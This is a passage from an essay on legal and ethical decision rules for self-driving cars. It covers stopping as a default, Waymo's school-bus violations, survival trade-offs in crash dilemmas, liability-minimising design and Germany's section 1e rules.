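*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes another danger, "deontological collapse". Translating law into instructions for a machine can erase the difference between what a person must do and what she may refrain from doing. An exception to the solid-line rule permits a driver to go round the wardrobe, but she may also wait for the police if the road makes her nervous. A program that passes whenever the exception's conditions hold turns this permission into an obligation.

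Whoever makes stopping the default has judged that delay is the lesser harm, even though stopping seems to avoid interpretation because the car neither breaks the rule nor claims an exception. That judgement is right only where nobody urgently needs the space. For the wardrobe, stopping works tolerably well and delays the passengers by a few minutes, but for the ambulance it is about the worst thing the car could do. The drafters of the German bill seem to have realised this, because they defined the minimal-risk condition as the greatest possible safety for other people, with due regard to the traffic. They explain in their notes that a car approaching its limits should not necessarily brake hard but should stop at the next opportunity.

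The German authorities approve each car only for particular areas, so they can also keep cars away from places where trouble is likely. The notes suggest excluding places with level crossings without barriers, or where farm and forest tracks meet the road. This reduces the number of hard cases, but unexpected obstacles, such as a wardrobe that has fallen off a lorry, can appear anywhere.

For slow problems, stopping and asking a person seems the best of the four responses, because the person can consider facts that aren't on any list and the car does little harm while it waits. An ambulance needs a faster response, so the car must have a listed exception and detect its surroundings well enough to apply it.

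### Waymo and the school buses

In the best-known recent failures in this area, driverless cars broke a rule that needed no exception. In Texas, Georgia and other American states, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation the following month. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses since the school year began.

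Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that month to correct the software, although it had already installed the update in November. Its cars in Austin kept passing school buses. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, began its own inquiry.

The board's preliminary report does describe a wrong answer by a remote worker. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent the worker a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. The report gives early findings and does not determine the cause. It also doesn't show that remote workers were to blame for the other cases, and Waymo's recall concerned the software.

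The rule was clear, and it clearly applied to a bus with its lights flashing. Either the car or a worker failed to recognize a fact, or the software responded to it wrongly. As far as the record shows, the failures did not involve a judgement that a passenger's time mattered more than a child's safety. Limiting machines to descriptive interpretation would not have helped. In the January case, a person gave the wrong answer to a purely descriptive question from the machine.

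The people responsible for the cars did make value judgements, and they had plenty of time to think about them. Engineers have to decide how high the estimated probability that a bus's signals are off must be before a car moves. If the estimates are accurate and the threshold is 99 per cent, a car that moves at that threshold will pass an active bus about once in every hundred such decisions. Raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent would prevent most of these errors but leave more cars waiting behind parked buses. The school district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school until it had solved the problem, and Waymo declined. Whether that was right depends on how one weighs the risk to children against the loss of a taxi service for a few hours a day.

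### The drunk driver and the child

Unavoidable harm raises a harder problem, because the car can no longer stop and has no time to ask anyone. Davis's example of the drunk driver and the child illustrates this. The table gives his figures for the two manoeuvres and adds two ways of choosing between them at random.

| Choice | Driver's chance of survival | Child's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
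|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the child | 5% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Favour the driver | 95% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 30% | 0.80 |
| Use a lottery that gives both the same chance | 37% | 37% | 0.74 |

The last column is the sum of the two chances of survival, and it is highest when the car favours the driver. Choosing by this sum assumes that a percentage point of survival is worth the same whoever gets it. Favouring the driver instead of the child raises his chance by 90 points and lowers hers by 50. If her survival counted for more than 1.8 times as much as his, the car should favour her. Counting both equally is an attractive view, but it is a value judgement that someone must make before using the sum to choose.

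Davis mentions a complication, which is that one might count years of life instead of lives. Suppose the child can expect another 75 years and the driver another 40. Favouring her saves about 43 years on average and favouring him about 42, so the car should narrowly favour the child. If the driver could expect 45 years, favouring him would save about 47 and favouring her about 44, so the car should favour him. A five-year difference in the driver's life expectancy would decide whether the child probably lived.

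Davis himself worries that the sum ignores fault. But a car would have to detect fault to take it into account, and its sensors show only a vehicle on the wrong side of the road. The driver may be drunk or may have had a heart attack. A court can order a blood test and hear witnesses, but the car would have to act without that evidence. One could also object that death is far too harsh a penalty for drunk driving. Someone who favours protecting the child would answer that the car is not punishing anyone, and that if somebody must bear the danger, it should be the person who created it.

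The lotteries are based on a different idea, that each person should have a fair chance. A car that favoured the child 64 per cent of the time would give the child and the driver each a 37 per cent chance of living. But it would save about one fewer life in every four such crashes than a car that always favoured the driver. Philosophers disagree about whether fairness can justify that loss.

Human drivers are mostly excused from these value judgements because nobody expects careful moral reasoning from someone with half a second to react. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that the makers of a crash program have no such excuse, because they write a general rule in advance. The law can regulate that rule, rather than only judging afterwards whether an individual driver deserves punishment. The car estimates probabilities on the road, but the weight it gives to each person comes from design or training,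 even if its makers never discussed it.

### Cars that minimise legal liability

A company might avoid choosing weights by letting the courts supply them. Davis discusses Bryan Casey's *Amoral Machines* (2017), which argues that profit-maximising companies will design machines, including self-driving cars, to minimise their legal liability. Davis thinks this prediction is probably right, at least in giving financial incentives a large role. He is unsure whether Casey also recommends designing machines this way, but says that if so, Casey is taking the view of Holmes's bad man.

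Ceci and Bianculli describe the same reasoning about bus fares. If the fine for travelling without a ticket is 10 euros and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, a passenger who cares only about money will not pay more than 1 euro for a ticket. A car that minimised liability would make the same calculation about injuries instead of fares.

Because compensation includes lost income, such a car would tend to protect high earners. Suppose the driver is a well-paid surgeon, and the car's maker would have to pay 3 million dollars if he died and 1 million if the child did. Favouring the child would cost an average of 3.3 million and favouring the driver 1.1 million, so the car would favour the driver. If he were a low-paid cleaner whose death cost the maker half a million, favouring the child would cost an average of 0.93 million and favouring the driver 0.98 million, so the car would narrowly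 favour the child.

If designers tell a car only to keep costs down, Davis expects it to protect people in their best earning years over the young and the old, men over women, and white people over people of colour, because the favoured groups earn more on average. The designers need not hold any of these preferences themselves.

Liability sometimes depends on things that matter morally. A court might cut the compensation for the surgeon's death to half a million because he was drunk, and the car would then favour the child. Lawmakers could also change what a death costs. Davis notes that the American judge Jack Weinstein has stopped lawyers from arguing for lower damages on the basis of race or ethnicity. If every death cost the same, a car that minimised its liability for deaths would minimise expected deaths. That would remove the preference for high earners, but the car would again favour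 the drunk driver over the child.

Insurers could distort the choice too. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out that a setting which minimised the damage one insurance company had to cover might increase the total damage, or put people in cheap cars at a disadvantage. She doubts competition would solve this, because manufacturers have little reason to sell a car that gives strangers a fair chance if their competitors don't. In surveys she cites, people generally approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but preferred to buy one that would protect its passengers.

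### The German rules on dilemmas

Germany was one of the first countries to regulate these choices. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an ethics commission of philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates. The commission published 20 rules in its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under these rules, a car that cannot avoid all harm must put human life before animals and property. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not choose by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission also held that real dilemmas depend too much on the situation for anyone to program a solution that is ethically beyond dispute.

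One of its members, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, gave an interview about the rules to his university, the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The headline of TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* includes the quote "programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

Section 1e turned two of these ideas into law. Under the Deutscher Bundestag bill, a car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. When the car cannot avoid harming one thing or another, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. When it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them differently based on personal characteristics. The drafters decided against rules for particular dilemmas because any list would have gaps.

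The legislature has already made the value judgement that life takes priority over property, and few people would disagree with it. That rule settles the choice for a car that must hit either a parked van or a pedestrian, unless swerving into the van might injure someone. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50 per cent chance of serious brain damage is worse than a 10 per cent chance of death, and the section gives no clear answer.

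In Davis's example both manoeuvres endanger a life, so the priority for life over property doesn't decide between them. The ban on personal characteristics rules out favouring the child because she is young, and presumably also counting years of life. It is unclear whether it rules out favouring her because the driver was at fault, since drunk driving is something he did and not obviously a personal characteristic. Section 1e seems to allow both maximising expected survivors, which a manufacturer could defend as reducing damage, and the equal lottery, which it could defend as giving nobody extra weight. The child has a 5 per cent chance of living under the first and a 37 per cent chance under the second.

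The commission's position on comparing numbers of lives is also unclear. As von Ungern-Sternberg reads it, the commission condemned sacrificing one person to save several others, but accepted minimising deaths among people who were already in imminent danger. She calls this "rather cryptic". She thinks a state may require cars to save the larger group but need not. In her view, this is compatible with the German constitutional court's decision to strike down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked planes, because traffic law protects road users and does not attack anyone. She adds that states already distribute risks of death in advance, for example through compulsory vaccination and waiting lists for donor organs. She would use a random generator where each option would kill one person.

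Personal characteristics can also re-enter the decision through the car's predictions. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites figures showing that a 70-year-old driver is about three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a comparable crash. Suppose a car must hit one of them, and estimates the risk of death at 30 per cent for the older driver and 10 per cent for the younger. If it minimises expected deaths, it will hit the younger one because of their age, even though it gives both lives the same weight. The same reasoning would lead a car to hit a cyclist who wears a helmet instead of one who doesn't, which penalises people for protecting themselves. Engineers could remove age and helmets from the estimates, but more people would then die. Deciding whether the car should use this information is therefore a value judgement, even if the estimates are accurate.

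So the German rules take some judgements away from the car and its makers but leave several of the hardest to the makers. Yu and Lu's proposed software for helping designers justify their choices shows how makers might decide these. It ranks legal and ethical principles and uses the designer's own preferences where the principles cannot resolve a conflict, as in a choice between two lives under section 1e. The bill would have the federal motor transport authority approve cars, but for a transitional period the authority could rely on the manufacturer's own declaration where it could not yet test a requirement. At least during that period, a company could have chosen between the sum and the lottery without any official examining the choice.

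The legislature could reasonably have gone further. It could have specified, without describing every crash, whether cars should maximise expected survivors, give people equal chances or take fault into account. Members of parliament would have found this unpleasant to debate, but they are better placed than a programmer to answer for the choice.

### How rare dilemmas are

A true dilemma requires several unlikely things at once. The car must have detected both people and have enough control to choose between them, but be unable to spare both by braking. Its estimates of each person's risk must also be reliable enough to act on. In most emergencies, braking hard in a straight line is the best response for everyone.

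Crash records seldom show whether a driver could have chosen between victims, so any estimate of how often this happens is a guess. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a rate of one fatal accident per million hours of human driving. If one in a thousand of those accidents involved a choice between victims, such a dilemma would occur about once in a billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drove ten hours a day would then meet one roughly every 27 years, or less often if the cars were safer than human drivers. By contrast, Waymo cars passed Austin's school buses about 20 times in a few months.

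Choices that shift small risks from one person to another are much more common. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, moving 30 centimetres towards the middle makes the cyclist safer and the people in oncoming cars slightly less safe. Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that engineers mostly work on unspectacular questions like these, about speed and position. Over millions of journeys, a car's position in its lane affects how many cyclists and how many drivers die, even though hardly anyone would call overtaking a cyclist a dilemma.
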